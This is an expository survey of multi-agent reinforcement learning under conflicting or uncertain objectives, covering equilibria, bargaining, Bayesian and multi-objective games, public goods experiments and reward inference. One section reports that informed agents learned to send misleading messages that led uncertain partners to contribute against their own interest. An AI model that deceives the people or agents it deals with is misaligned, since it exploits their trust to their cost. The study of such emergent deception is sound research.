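# Learning, bargaining and coordination among agents with uncertain or conflicting objectives

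## Background: games between learning agents with different goals

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn in a shared environment and affect each other's results. Sometimes the agents share a goal, like robots clearing a warehouse, and sometimes their goals are exactly opposed, like those of two chess players. Most dealings between people or firms fall between these cases, because the parties want different things but can still do better together than apart. Game theory has studied such situations since the middle of the twentieth century, and its terms also apply to agents that learn.

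Suppose a manufacturer trains an agent to buy steel brackets at a low price, and a supplier trains another to sell them at a high price. Neither company shows the other how it trained its agent or what it asked the agent to do, and the agents first meet to negotiate a real order. The manufacturer would pay up to 100 euros a box, and the supplier can make a box for 60. Any price in between leaves both companies better off, and their combined gain from a deal, called the surplus, is 40 euros a box. But each euro the buying agent saves is a euro the selling agent loses, and if both hold out for nearly all of the surplus, they make no deal and gain nothing. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) start from such a pair of companies in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, and call them principals, meaning those on whose behalf the agents act.

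### From one learner to several

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such agents. An agent repeatedly observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A training algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that brought more reward, in order to increase the return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

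Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a small example with discount factor γ = 0.9. An agent walks along a corridor of three cells and earns 1 on entering the last. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The expected return V from the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.976. From the first cell it is about 0.857. This is a complete reinforcement learning problem with a clearly defined best policy, which is to keep walking.

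A Markov game puts several agents into such a model. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the "stochastic game", and Michael Littman brought it into reinforcement learning in 1994. It has a set of states, and in each state every agent chooses an action at the same moment. The choices together form the joint action. The state and the joint action fix the probabilities of the next state. Each agent i also has its own reward function rᵢ, a rule that gives the agent a number for each state and joint action. If π stands for the policies of all the agents, agent i's expected return is

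Jᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ·rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²·rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ is the state and aₜ the joint action at step t. In the bracket trade, the state could be the offers made so far and the time left, and the joint action whatever the two agents do in one round. On a deal at price p the buying agent's reward is 100 − p and the selling agent's is p − 60.

Garrido-Merchán points out that the only changes from the single-agent model are that the action and the reward are each now a list with one entry per agent. With these changes, "best" no longer has a plain meaning, because Jᵢ depends on every agent's policy and agent i controls only its own. One can still speak of the best joint policy when all the reward functions are identical, but not when they differ, because there is then no single number to maximise.

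Agents often see only part of the state (the selling agent cannot look into the manufacturer's warehouse), so Stastny and colleagues let an agent's policy depend on its whole history of observations and actions.

### Stable outcomes and wasteful ones

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the highest return it can get while the other agents' policies stay as they are. If every agent is playing a best response to the rest, their policies form a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, for every agent i and every other policy πᵢ′ it might adopt,

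Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

where π₋ᵢ means the policies of everyone except i. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium. It may have many, and they can differ a great deal in what they pay.

Equilibrium tests only whether an outcome is stable. Pareto optimality is a separate test, which an outcome passes if no agent can do better without another doing worse. This test is weak, since an outcome in which one agent takes everything usually passes it.

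Agents can also tie their choices to something they both observe. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a device draws a joint action at random from known probabilities and sends each agent its own part. The probabilities form an equilibrium if no agent, having seen its part, expects to gain by doing something else while the others follow theirs. The simplest device is a coin that both agents can see. For software, Garrido-Merchán suggests a shared random seed, but he notes that the agents can then no longer run independently, because both must be able to read the seed when they act.

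The disagreement point is what each agent receives if they reach no agreement. In the bracket trade it is zero for both. If a rival supplier offers the manufacturer the same box for 90, the buying agent can gain 10 by buying there instead. The surplus from dealing with the first supplier then falls from 40 to 30, and the buying agent has no reason to consider a price above 90. This narrows the range of possible bargains, even though the trade itself is unchanged. Garrido-Merchán remarks that designers must specify the disagreement point but usually leave it implicit.

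### Three small games

A payoff table is about the smallest possible Markov game, with one state and one step in the notation of *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the tables below, one agent picks the row and the other picks the column, and neither sees the other's choice. The row agent's payoff comes first.

Pure coordination:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

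The two agents want the same thing. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria, and neither agent prefers one to the other, but they can still fail to coordinate by choosing different actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, enlarge the game to ten identical levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and earn a point only if they pull the same one. Because they have no way to tell the levers apart, their expected score is 0.1 points.

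Agents that learn together don't have this trouble, because they drift onto some lever and stay there. The trouble comes back when they meet agents from elsewhere. Researchers therefore distinguish self-play, which pairs agents that trained together, from cross-play, which pairs agents that trained in separate runs. For games with a shared reward, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard definitions. Let π and ρ be the pairs of policies that came out of two training runs. The cross-play score is

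XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ]

so that each run supplies the first player once and the second player once. With many runs one fills a square table, a row and a column for each run. The average of the diagonal is the self-play score and the average of everything else is the cross-play score.

Take three runs of the two-letter game above, of which two settled on A and one on B. Every run scores 1 with itself. Of the six pairings between different runs only two match, so the cross-play average is 1/3 and the gap is 2/3. A developer who looked only at the diagonal would think the problem solved. (If the agents have different reward functions, the same table needs a separate entry for each agent's return.)

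The prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents have no difficulty coordinating in this game, because each does better by defecting whatever it expects of the other. If the partner cooperates, defecting yields 5 instead of 3; if the partner defects, it yields 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection, with payoffs (1, 1), is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only outcome that is not Pareto-optimal, since both agents prefer (3, 3). Garrido-Merchán observes that a designer who asks only that the agents reach equilibrium is asking for a total payoff of 2 when 6 is available.

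A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all of them lose if all do so. Always cooperating doesn't solve the problem, because a partner can then defect and get a payoff of 5 every time. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real case in which crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting sites sent so much traffic that some of the sites went down. The crawlers' operators presumably did not want this, since they could not download data from a site that was down.

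Bach or Stravinsky, in its symmetric form:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Two friends want to go to a concert together, but the row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers the other concert. Going together to either concert is a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal. Neither player gains by going alone, so neither has the selfish incentive to defect found in the prisoner's dilemma. But if each insists on its favourite, both get zero. Stastny and colleagues call a game like this, with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the agents rank differently, a bargaining problem.

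In the third Nash equilibrium, both players randomise in private. Each picks its own favourite with probability 3/5, which makes the other indifferent between the two concerts. They then meet with probability 12/25, and each expects a payoff of 1.2, less than either would get by giving in to the other's preference. They do much better if they both see the same fair coin toss and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. Each then expects 2.5, and neither has a reason to deviate, since that would mean sitting alone.

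The coin looks like an obvious answer because the game treats the two players alike. The steel bracket companies' agents have no common coin, and the companies' circumstances differ, so what counts as an even split is open to argument. The companies would need to agree on a welfare function, a rule that scores an outcome for the whole group from the individual payoffs, and they may well favour different ones.

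### Four difficulties

For all three tables, we assume that both agents know the whole table, but their objectives can still conflict. If the two companies truthfully tell each other about the 100 and the 60, they still have to agree on a price, because those figures alone don't determine one.

Usually an agent does not know the others' objectives. Suppose the selling agent thinks the manufacturer's limit is equally likely to be 100 or 70, and it can make one final offer. If it asks for 69, it is sure of a sale and gains 9. If it asks for 99, it gains 39 half of the time, or 19.5 on average, so it asks for 99. Half of the time the deal collapses, although neither side was irrational or spiteful and a price between 60 and 70 would have suited both companies. Game theorists call an agent's private information, including its objective, its type. If the partner's type and policy stay fixed, Garrido-Merchán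 notes, the agent faces a Bayesian inference problem. It starts with a probability for each possible partner and revises these probabilities as it watches what the partner does.

An agent may also not know how far its interests match the others'. This differs from not knowing their objectives in full. The selling agent above did not know the buyer's limit, but it did know that the buyer wanted a lower price. Suppose instead that an agent earns 1 if it and its partner name the same letter, and 0 otherwise, and that it has no idea what the partner earns. If the partner has the same payoffs, the agent should announce its letter and stick to it. If the partner earns 1 when the letters differ, announcing earns the agent nothing, while choosing by a secret coin toss earns it 1/2 on average. The agent's own reward function is identical in both cases, so the agent cannot use it to decide between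 the two strategies. For the same reason, it does not know whether to trust what the partner tells it. When sending a message does not itself reduce an agent's payoff, the degree of misalignment limits how much information messages can carry, and according to Garrido-Merchán, a wider channel does not raise that limit.

Finally, principals can hold different beliefs about the world. Suppose the manufacturer thinks steel prices have an 80% chance of rising, and the supplier thinks the chance is 20%. They could sign a side contract under which the supplier pays the manufacturer 10 if prices rise and receives 10 if they don't. Each expects to gain 6 by its own beliefs, but the contract only moves money between them, so their combined gain is zero whatever happens. Whether the contract is mutually beneficial depends on whether one evaluates it by each party's own beliefs or by a single set of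 probabilities for both. Standard models avoid this question by assuming that everyone started with the same probabilities. Stastny and colleagues mention beliefs, along with the choice among equilibria, as a matter on which reasonable agents can differ.

### Learning against learners

If every agent but one has stopped learning, the remaining agent can treat the others as part of its environment. For each of its own actions, it averages over what the others will do, which gives it an ordinary single-agent problem with fixed probabilities and rewards. Garrido-Merchán states as an exact result that the best policy in this problem is a best response to the others.

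The result no longer holds once the others learn too. Their policies change, so the averages change, and an action that was good earlier may now be bad for reasons the agent can't directly observe. Stored experience also becomes outdated, because it records play against policies the others no longer use.

Agents that learn at the same time can keep failing to coordinate, even in a game as simple as Bach or Stravinsky. Suppose the row agent starts with Bach and the column agent with Stravinsky, and after every round each switches to the best response to the other's last action. The row agent moves to Stravinsky as the column agent moves to Bach, so their choices still don't match and both switch back. This can continue forever, with both agents earning zero. Each update is out of date by the time it takes effect because the other agent has also switched. Slower or noisier learning will often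 break this particular loop. Another approach is opponent shaping, which trains an agent to take account of how its actions change what the others learn.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied learning rules in which an agent uses its own payoffs and the others' observed behaviour, without knowing the others' payoffs. Separately trained agents have roughly this information. In 2003 they proved that no smooth, deterministic and memoryless rule of this kind reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Garrido-Merchán rightly warns against reading too much into the theorem, because in 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell showed that rules with some randomness and a memory of two rounds do settle on a pure equilibrium, in which no agent randomises, in any game that has one. The prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky both qualify. But Bach or Stravinsky has two pure equilibria, and the 2006 result doesn't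 determine which one the agents will reach, so either company's agent could get the payoff of 3.

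## Describing a game whose objectives are unknown or have several parts

A Markov game needs one reward function for each agent, and a designer often can't write them all down. There are separate models for three such cases. In the first, the function exists but only its owner knows it. In the second, a principal wants several things and hasn't decided how much of one to give up for another. In the third, nobody is sure whether a situation rewards cooperation, because that depends on a fact about the environment that the agents can only estimate.

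### Private objectives

In 1967 and 1968 John Harsanyi published the standard model for agents that do not know each other's objectives, the Bayesian game. Before play begins, chance draws a type θᵢ for every agent i from a joint probability distribution, the prior, which all the agents know. Each agent sees only its own type. The reward functions depend on the types, and a policy must specify what the agent would do for each type it might have. This turns an unknown game into a known game with a random first move that each agent sees only in part.

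The equilibrium condition is the Nash condition with an average over the types that the others may have. For every agent i, every type θᵢ and every other policy πᵢ′,

Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) · Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; θ) ≥ Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) · Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ; θ)

where the sums run over the other agents' types θ₋ᵢ, and p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) is their probability given agent i's own type.

In a variant of the concert game, the row agent still earns 3 for company at Bach and 2 for company at Stravinsky, but it does not know whether the column agent wants company. A sociable column agent has the payoffs of the original table, while a solitary one earns 3 for hearing Stravinsky alone, 2 for hearing Bach alone and 0 if the two meet. If both types have probability 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which the row agent and the sociable type go to Bach and the solitary type goes to Stravinsky. The row agent's expected payoff is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.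 Switching to Stravinsky would lower it to 2 × 1/2 = 1, because the row agent would meet only the solitary type. Neither column type gains by switching.

Now let the row agent send an invitation first, and suppose that sociable agents answer 80% of invitations and solitary ones 30%. No answer comes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the column agent is sociable becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22

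With the column types' policies unchanged, Bach is now worth 3 × 0.22 ≈ 0.67 to the row agent and Stravinsky 2 × 0.78 ≈ 1.56, so the old policies no longer form an equilibrium. In the only one left, the row agent picks Bach with probability 0.4, the sociable type goes to Stravinsky and the solitary type picks Bach about half of the time. (Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same kind of updating to whole reward functions.)

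All of this requires that the agents start from the same prior and know that they do. Suppose the row agent starts from a prior of 1/2, while a sociable column agent believes that everyone starts from 0.22. The row agent goes to Bach. The column agent works out its part of the other equilibrium and goes to Stravinsky. Both wanted company and calculated correctly, but they solved different games, so both earn zero.

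If the agents know each other's priors, the condition can still be stated using each agent's own probabilities. But there is then no common set of probabilities for judging an outcome, which was the difficulty with the side bet on steel prices. If they do not know each other's priors, each also needs beliefs about the other's prior, beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Hypergame theory, which *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) traces to work by Bennett in 1980, drops the assumption of a shared game and lets each player have its own perception of the game. It can represent false beliefs and deception, but the designer has to model every player's perception separately.

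A Bayesian game suits a designer who can list the objectives a partner might have and justify the probability assigned to each. With agents from an unknown developer, these probabilities are usually the hardest part to justify, so it helps to check how much the equilibrium changes when they do. In the concert game, the first equilibrium holds for any probability of a sociable partner above 0.4.

### Several objectives for one agent

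An agent can also be unsure of its own trade-offs. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, use the example of two commuters who each choose between a taxi and a train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, and the commuters split the fare if both choose it. A train ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30. Each commuter's result is a pair (cost, time), and lower is better in both:

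| | Taxi | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | (10, 10), (10, 10) | (20, 10), (5, 30) |
| Train | (5, 30), (20, 10) | (5, 30), (5, 30) |

The type of game depends on the commuters' utility function, a rule that turns each pair of cost and time into one number. Suppose a commuter counts a unit of time as w units of cost. A train ride then totals 5 + 30w, a shared taxi 10 + 10w and a taxi alone 20 + 10w. A commuter with w below 0.25 takes the train whatever the other does, and one with w above 0.75 always takes the taxi. Between these values, a commuter wants the taxi only if the other takes it too. If both have w = 0.5, each has a total of 15 in a shared taxi and 20 on the train, and sharing a taxi and both taking the train are both Nash equilibria. They may therefore end up on the train although both would prefer to share a taxi.

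Rădulescu and colleagues describe situations in which the designer can't simplify the problem by fixing w before training and working with one number from then on. If the objectives are goods for sale, their prices may change before training ends. A patient choosing between treatments usually can't say in advance how many side effects they would accept for a better chance of a cure, but can choose when shown the options. In such cases the designer can compute a coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every utility function the user might have, and leave the choice of policy until later.

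Even when the utility function is known, there is still a choice between applying it to the average outcome and averaging the utilities of the individual outcomes. Suppose a kitchen robot gathers x units of flour and y units of eggs, and the utility is the number of cakes they make, u = xy. One policy gathers either (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. Its average outcome is (2, 2), and u(2, 2) = 4. But both possible outcomes have a utility of 0, so the average utility is 0.

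The first calculation, u(E[return]), is the scalarised expected return. It is the right criterion if the kitchen stores ingredients over many days and bakes from the stock. The second, E[u(return)], is the expected scalarised return, and it is right if the kitchen must bake every evening with what came in that day. The two always agree when u is a weighted sum, such as u = x + y. When u is curved, they can differ by as much as they do here. In the commuting example, a person with a monthly travel budget needs the first criterion, and a person who must be on time every day needs the second.

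The second criterion also makes training harder, because a robot's best action depends on everything it has collected so far. For example, a robot that already holds four units of flour should look for eggs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step and does not normally keep a record of what has been collected.

### When no equilibrium exists

Rădulescu and colleagues classify multi-agent settings by whether the agents all receive the same team reward vector or each receive their own, and by whether one utility function applies to the whole team or each agent has its own. If everything is shared, a coverage set is enough, because all the agents will pursue the same utility once it is known. If the utility functions differ, the agents have reason to pursue different outcomes even when their rewards are identical.

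In that setting the choice of criterion decides whether a Nash equilibrium exists at all. In this small game both agents receive the same vector:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Bottom | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

The row agent's utility is x² + y², so it prefers lopsided results, while the column agent's utility is xy, so it prefers balanced ones. Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. The expected vector is (2p + 2q, 4 − 2p − 2q).

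Under the scalarised expected return, the column agent wants the expected vector to be (2, 2), which it can always achieve by setting q = 1 − p. The row agent wants the vector to be as far from (2, 2) as possible, so it plays Top for certain if q is above 1/2 and Bottom for certain if q is below 1/2. If the row agent plays Top, the column agent responds with Right. The row agent then switches to Bottom, the column agent switches to Left, and the row agent returns to Top. At p = q = 1/2 the row agent gets 8, but it could get 10 by playing Top for certain. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, with or without randomising. Rădulescu and co-authors published an example of this kind in 2020, with three actions for each agent.

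Under the other criterion, applying the utility functions to every cell first gives an ordinary table of numbers, so Nash's theorem applies. In equilibrium, both agents choose by tossing a fair coin, and the row agent expects 12 while the column agent expects 2. The problem under the first criterion arises because the row agent prefers extremes, and mixing its actions produces an average that it dislikes. If every agent's utility function is concave, meaning that an average of two results is worth at least the average of their utilities, an equilibrium exists in any such finite table. A designer who must use the first criterion should check the shape of the utility functions before looking for an equilibrium.

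### Equilibrium before the weights are known

If the utility functions are not available, an equilibrium can still be defined directly from the agents' objectives. In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) define a Pareto-Nash equilibrium for Markov games as a joint policy from which no agent, changing only its own policy, can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. They prove that every finite Markov game of fixed length has such an equilibrium, and that a joint policy is one exactly when, for some choice of positive weights, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which each agent maximizes a weighted sum of its objectives. The same idea was used earlier for one-shot games with vector payoffs.

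In one half of the proof, a policy change that improved one objective and worsened none would raise every weighted sum with positive weights. No agent can therefore have such a change available at a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game. The other half is harder because a policy's return in a Markov game is not a simple average over its actions. Lin and colleagues show that the return vectors an agent can reach against fixed partners form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. For each efficient point of a polytope, some set of positive weights makes that point the best.

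The result lets developers use existing solvers for single-reward games, even when they learn the weights late. Lin and colleagues' method explores the environment without weights, then solves the game for whichever weights it is later given. Their guarantee covers the amount of data but not the computing time, because it assumes access to a program that finds exact Nash equilibria.

The Pareto-Nash condition is a very weak standard for a good outcome, though. All four outcomes in the commuting table meet it, including the one with both commuters on the train, which two commuters with w = 0.5 would gladly leave. Whatever the other commuter does, changing from taxi to train saves money but loses time, so a change in either direction never improves both. Lin and colleagues' numerical test is weaker still. It measures how much an agent can improve all of its objectives at once, and this gap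 is zero for an agent that takes (0, 0) when (1, 0) is available, because the second objective doesn't improve.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which a whole team can do better on every objective. Two agents draw their actions from normal distributions with variance 1, and each controls only its own mean, μ₁ or μ₂, between −1 and 1. The team has two expected returns:

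R₁ = (1/√3) · exp[ −(μ₁ − 1)²/4 − (μ₂ − 1)²/6 ]

R₂ = (√2/3) · exp[ −(μ₁ + 1)²/6 − (μ₂ + 1)²/3 ]

Raising either mean increases R₁ and decreases R₂. No agent acting alone can raise one return without lowering the other, so every pair of means is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. But if the agents move together from (0, 0) to (1/4, −1/4), both returns rise, R₁ by about 1.6% (a factor of e^(1/64)) and R₂ by about 5.3% (a factor of e^(5/96)).

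The agents can gain by moving together because each is better at raising a different objective. Near (0, 0), a small step δ upwards by the first agent raises log R₁ by δ/2 and lowers log R₂ by δ/3. An equal step downwards by the second agent lowers log R₁ by δ/3 and raises log R₂ by 2δ/3. Together, the two steps raise log R₁ by δ/6 and log R₂ by δ/3. An equilibrium test does not detect this gain because it moves only one agent at a time.

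Wang and colleagues respond by giving each agent its own weights and learning the weights that help the team. In a second small example, two agents with the same weights reach a return of at most −1.5625, while suitable separate weights let them reach the best possible return, −1.5. Swapping those separate weights between the agents leaves them at −1.75, so it matters which agent gets which. In a task where two agents must cover two landmarks, the method succeeded in every trial, against 80% for the strongest standard method, though over only three training runs. In a traffic simulation, it did about as well as an ordinary learner when nothing encouraged the vehicles' weights to differ (69.6% of vehicles completed their route, against 68.6%).

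### Not knowing whether interests align

In some settings all the agents share the same doubt about the game. Two firms may wonder whether a joint research project will return more than they put in. If it will, they should both invest, and if not, neither should. The Extended Public Goods Game is a simple model of this. Each of n agents holds some coins and either contributes all of them to a common pot or keeps them. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally, so that agent i receives

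uᵢ = (f/n) × (all coins contributed) + (coins that agent i kept)

For two agents with 4 coins each, the payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's first:

| Factor f | Both contribute | Only row contributes | Only column contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| 1.5 | 6, 6 | 3, 7 | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |
| 3.5 | 14, 14 | 7, 11 | 11, 7 | 4, 4 |

Contributing changes an agent's own payoff by 2f − 4, whatever the other agent does, so it benefits the agent when f is above 2. It raises the pair's total payoff when f is above 1. The game is therefore a social dilemma when f is between 1 and 2, for example at f = 1.5. The literature calls games with f below 1 competitive, which is a little misleading. At f = 0.5, each agent would like the other to contribute, but the total payoff is not fixed, and both agents would rather keep their coins than both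 contribute.

*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) trains agents that see the factor f only through noise. In each training round, two agents from a pool of ten play 200 games with f between 0.5 and 3.5. Each agent's reading of f is the true value plus normal noise with standard deviation 2, cut off at zero. This is a Bayesian game in which an agent's type is its reading. The agents are deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the return of each action. Each network has only one hidden layer of four units, so the results may not carry over to larger agents.

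Orzan and colleagues then tried two ways to restore cooperation. One is a reputation, good or bad, that the partner can see. An agent earns a good one by contributing when it meets a partner in good standing and refusing when it meets one in bad standing. The other is an intrinsic reward, an extra payoff for what the agent would have earned if its partner had acted as it did. They gave this imagined payoff a weight of 0.9 and the real one 0.1. The middle columns below show how often the agents contributed, averaged over 20 runs:

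| Factor f | No noise | Noise | Noise, reputation | Noise, intrinsic reward | Best use of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The last column is a calculated benchmark. All values of the factor f between 0.5 and 3.5 are equally likely, so a self-interested agent with a single reading does best to contribute when the reading is above 2. When f is really 3.5, such an agent would contribute 77% of the time, but the trained agents contributed only 40% of the time. Some of the lost cooperation therefore comes from poor learning, and the rest from missing information. Reputation and intrinsic reward bring the rates near the benchmark, but the agents may not have learned the rule behind it.

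The most dramatic-looking result, the fall from 0.78 to 0.16 at f = 1.5, starts from an oddly high value. Refusing is the dominant choice at that f, and simpler learners that stored their estimates in a table did refuse. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the networks were still following behavior learned in the many training games where contributing is worthwhile.

Adding agents that always follow the reputation rule had a stronger effect. When they made up 90% of the pool, the contribution rate reached 0.98 at f = 1.5 and 1.00 at f = 3.5, but it also rose to 0.45 at f = 0.5, where contributing makes both agents poorer. Combining these agents with the intrinsic reward lowered the rate to 0.13 at f = 0.5 and to 0.81 at f = 1.5. The reputation system uses the true value of f to decide when to judge an agent, so in practice someone running it would have to know f, which the agents themselves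 don't know.

### Messages between uncertain agents

If one agent knows the factor and the other doesn't, they could talk. In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023) let agents send symbols with no fixed meaning before they act. They trained the agents with REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, on factors of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

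When one agent saw f exactly and the other saw it with a noise of 2, the uncertain agent learned to contribute almost regardless of the game if the informed agent could send it messages. At f = 3.5, the messages raised the uncertain agent's contribution rate from 80% to 97%, which is good for both agents. But at f = 0.5 they raised it from 17% to 95%, while the informed agent itself contributed only 9% of the time.

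One can calculate how this changed the payoffs, because an agent's average payoff depends only on how often each of the two contributes. Compared with play without messages, the uncertain agent's average falls from about 3.5 coins to 1.2 at f = 0.5. Over all four factors, it falls from 7.5 to 6.9, while the informed agent's rises from 7.5 to 8.7.

The uncertain agent may have kept listening partly because the training method included an extra term that encouraged agents to let messages change their actions. Such a term is commonly used to get communication started, but in a game with conflicting interests it also trains an agent to be gullible. Without this term, the receiver might have learned to ignore the sender. A statistical model of past readings offered some protection. With it, messages raised the uncertain agent's rate at f = 0.5 only from 0.36 to 0.47.

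Two agents that were both uncertain, with a smaller noise of 0.5, had less to gain from deceiving each other. With messages and the statistical model, they contributed 65% of the time at f = 1.5, compared with 32% for two fully informed agents that could also send messages. But three fully informed agents contributed 95% of the time at f = 3.5 without messages and only 33% with them, even though contributing is the best choice for each of them at that factor. *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of this study, again reports that messages help equally uncertain agents and that informed agents use them to deceive.

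The studies seem to disagree about the effect of noise. With REINFORCE and no messages, a noise of 0.5 for both agents raised contributions at f = 1.5 from 0.02 to 0.20, while in the 2024 study noise lowered them. This is probably because noise makes agents confuse one game with another, so their behaviour becomes more similar across games. A rate that starts near zero can then only rise, while one that starts at 0.78 will probably fall. In their slides on this line of work, *Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Grossi, Orzan and colleagues lean towards a positive effect of uncertainty on cooperation, but they add that all the results are empirical and the exact conditions are unknown.

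Attitudes to risk might be one of those conditions. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) splits each agent's payoff into its share of the pot, g, and the coins it kept, k, and gives it the utility g^β + k. It calls an agent with β below 1 risk-averse and one with β above 1 risk-seeking. The exponent can change which choice is better. At f = 3.5 and β = 0.5, an agent whose partner contributes gets √14 ≈ 3.7 by contributing and √7 + 4 ≈ 6.6 by keeping its coins, so it keeps them, even though contributing would earn it more coins. At f = 1.5 and β = 1.5, contributing is better whatever the partner does.

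In the experiments, agents with β below 1 cooperated much less, with or without noise. Under noise, a β above 1 increased cooperation in games where keeping the coins is the dominant choice. This probably does not measure an attitude to risk, because Orzan and colleagues trained the agents on the scalarised expected return, which applies the utility function to the average return. Two policies with the same average therefore score the same, however much their results vary. Under this criterion, β changes how much an agent values its share of the pot compared with the coins it keeps. Studying caution about a single uncertain investment would require training the agents on the expected scalarised return, which applies the utility function to each outcome before averaging.

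## Inferring what another agent wants from what it does

A Bayesian game requires a probability for each objective a partner might have, and often the only evidence for these probabilities is the partner's past behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning uses that behavior to estimate a reward function, by searching for one under which the observed choices would have been good.

Many reward functions usually pass this test. One that gives every outcome the same reward makes every choice optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Inference is harder still in games, because an agent's behaviour depends on its partner's policy as well as its own reward. Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepts a price of 95 for a box of brackets. Its reward function may put little weight on saving money, or it may have learned that this supplier never goes below 95. Someone who has only seen the agent deal with this supplier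 can't tell what it would accept from another.

### From choice frequencies to rewards

Much of the recent theory uses a Stackelberg game, in which one agent, the leader, commits to a policy and the other, the follower, responds to it. The follower knows how likely each of the leader's actions is, but not which one the leader will draw. If the leader plays action a with probability μ(a), the follower's average reward for its own action b is

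r̄(b) = Σ μ(a) · r(a, b)

where the sum runs over the leader's actions. A perfectly rational follower would always pick the action with the highest average, and an observer would learn nothing about how the other actions compare. Researchers therefore usually assume that the follower makes mistakes, and that it makes costly ones less often. In the softmax response, it picks b with probability

ν(b) = exp(η · r̄(b)) / Σ exp(η · r̄(b′))

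where the sum runs over all its actions b′. With η = 0 the follower chooses at random, and with a very large η it almost always chooses the best action. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives the reward back:

r̄(b) − r̄(b′) = (1/η) · log( ν(b) / ν(b′) )

Suppose η = 1 and the follower picks b1 in 73 of 100 rounds and b2 in the other 27. Then b1 is worth about log(73/27) ≈ 1 more to the follower than b2. With only 100 rounds, the sampling error is large, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 1.44.

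This calculation gives only the difference between the payoffs, since payoffs of 1 and 0 produce the same frequencies as payoffs of 4 and 3. The observer also has to know η, because η and the reward appear only as a product. With η = 2, the same frequencies would mean a difference of 0.5.

The constant can even vary with the leader's action. Adding 10 to both of the follower's payoffs when the leader plays a2 wouldn't change how the follower responds, although the follower would now much prefer the leader to play a2. The follower's responses therefore don't reveal how much it gains from the leader's choice, which anyone who wants to divide a surplus fairly needs to know.

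### What a fixed partner hides

Suppose the leader always plays a1, where the follower's two actions pay it 1 and 0. At a2, which the leader never plays, there are two possibilities:

| Follower's reward | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays a2, first case | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays a2, second case | 0 | 5 |

With η = 1, the follower picks b1 in 73% of rounds in both cases, so no number of observations can tell them apart. If the leader instead plays each action half of the time, the average rewards in the first case are still 1 and 0, and the follower still picks b1 73% of the time. In the second case, the average rewards become 0.5 and 2.5, and the share of b1 falls to 12%. Seeing the follower pick b1 twice in ten rounds then multiplies the odds of the second case against the first by about 350.

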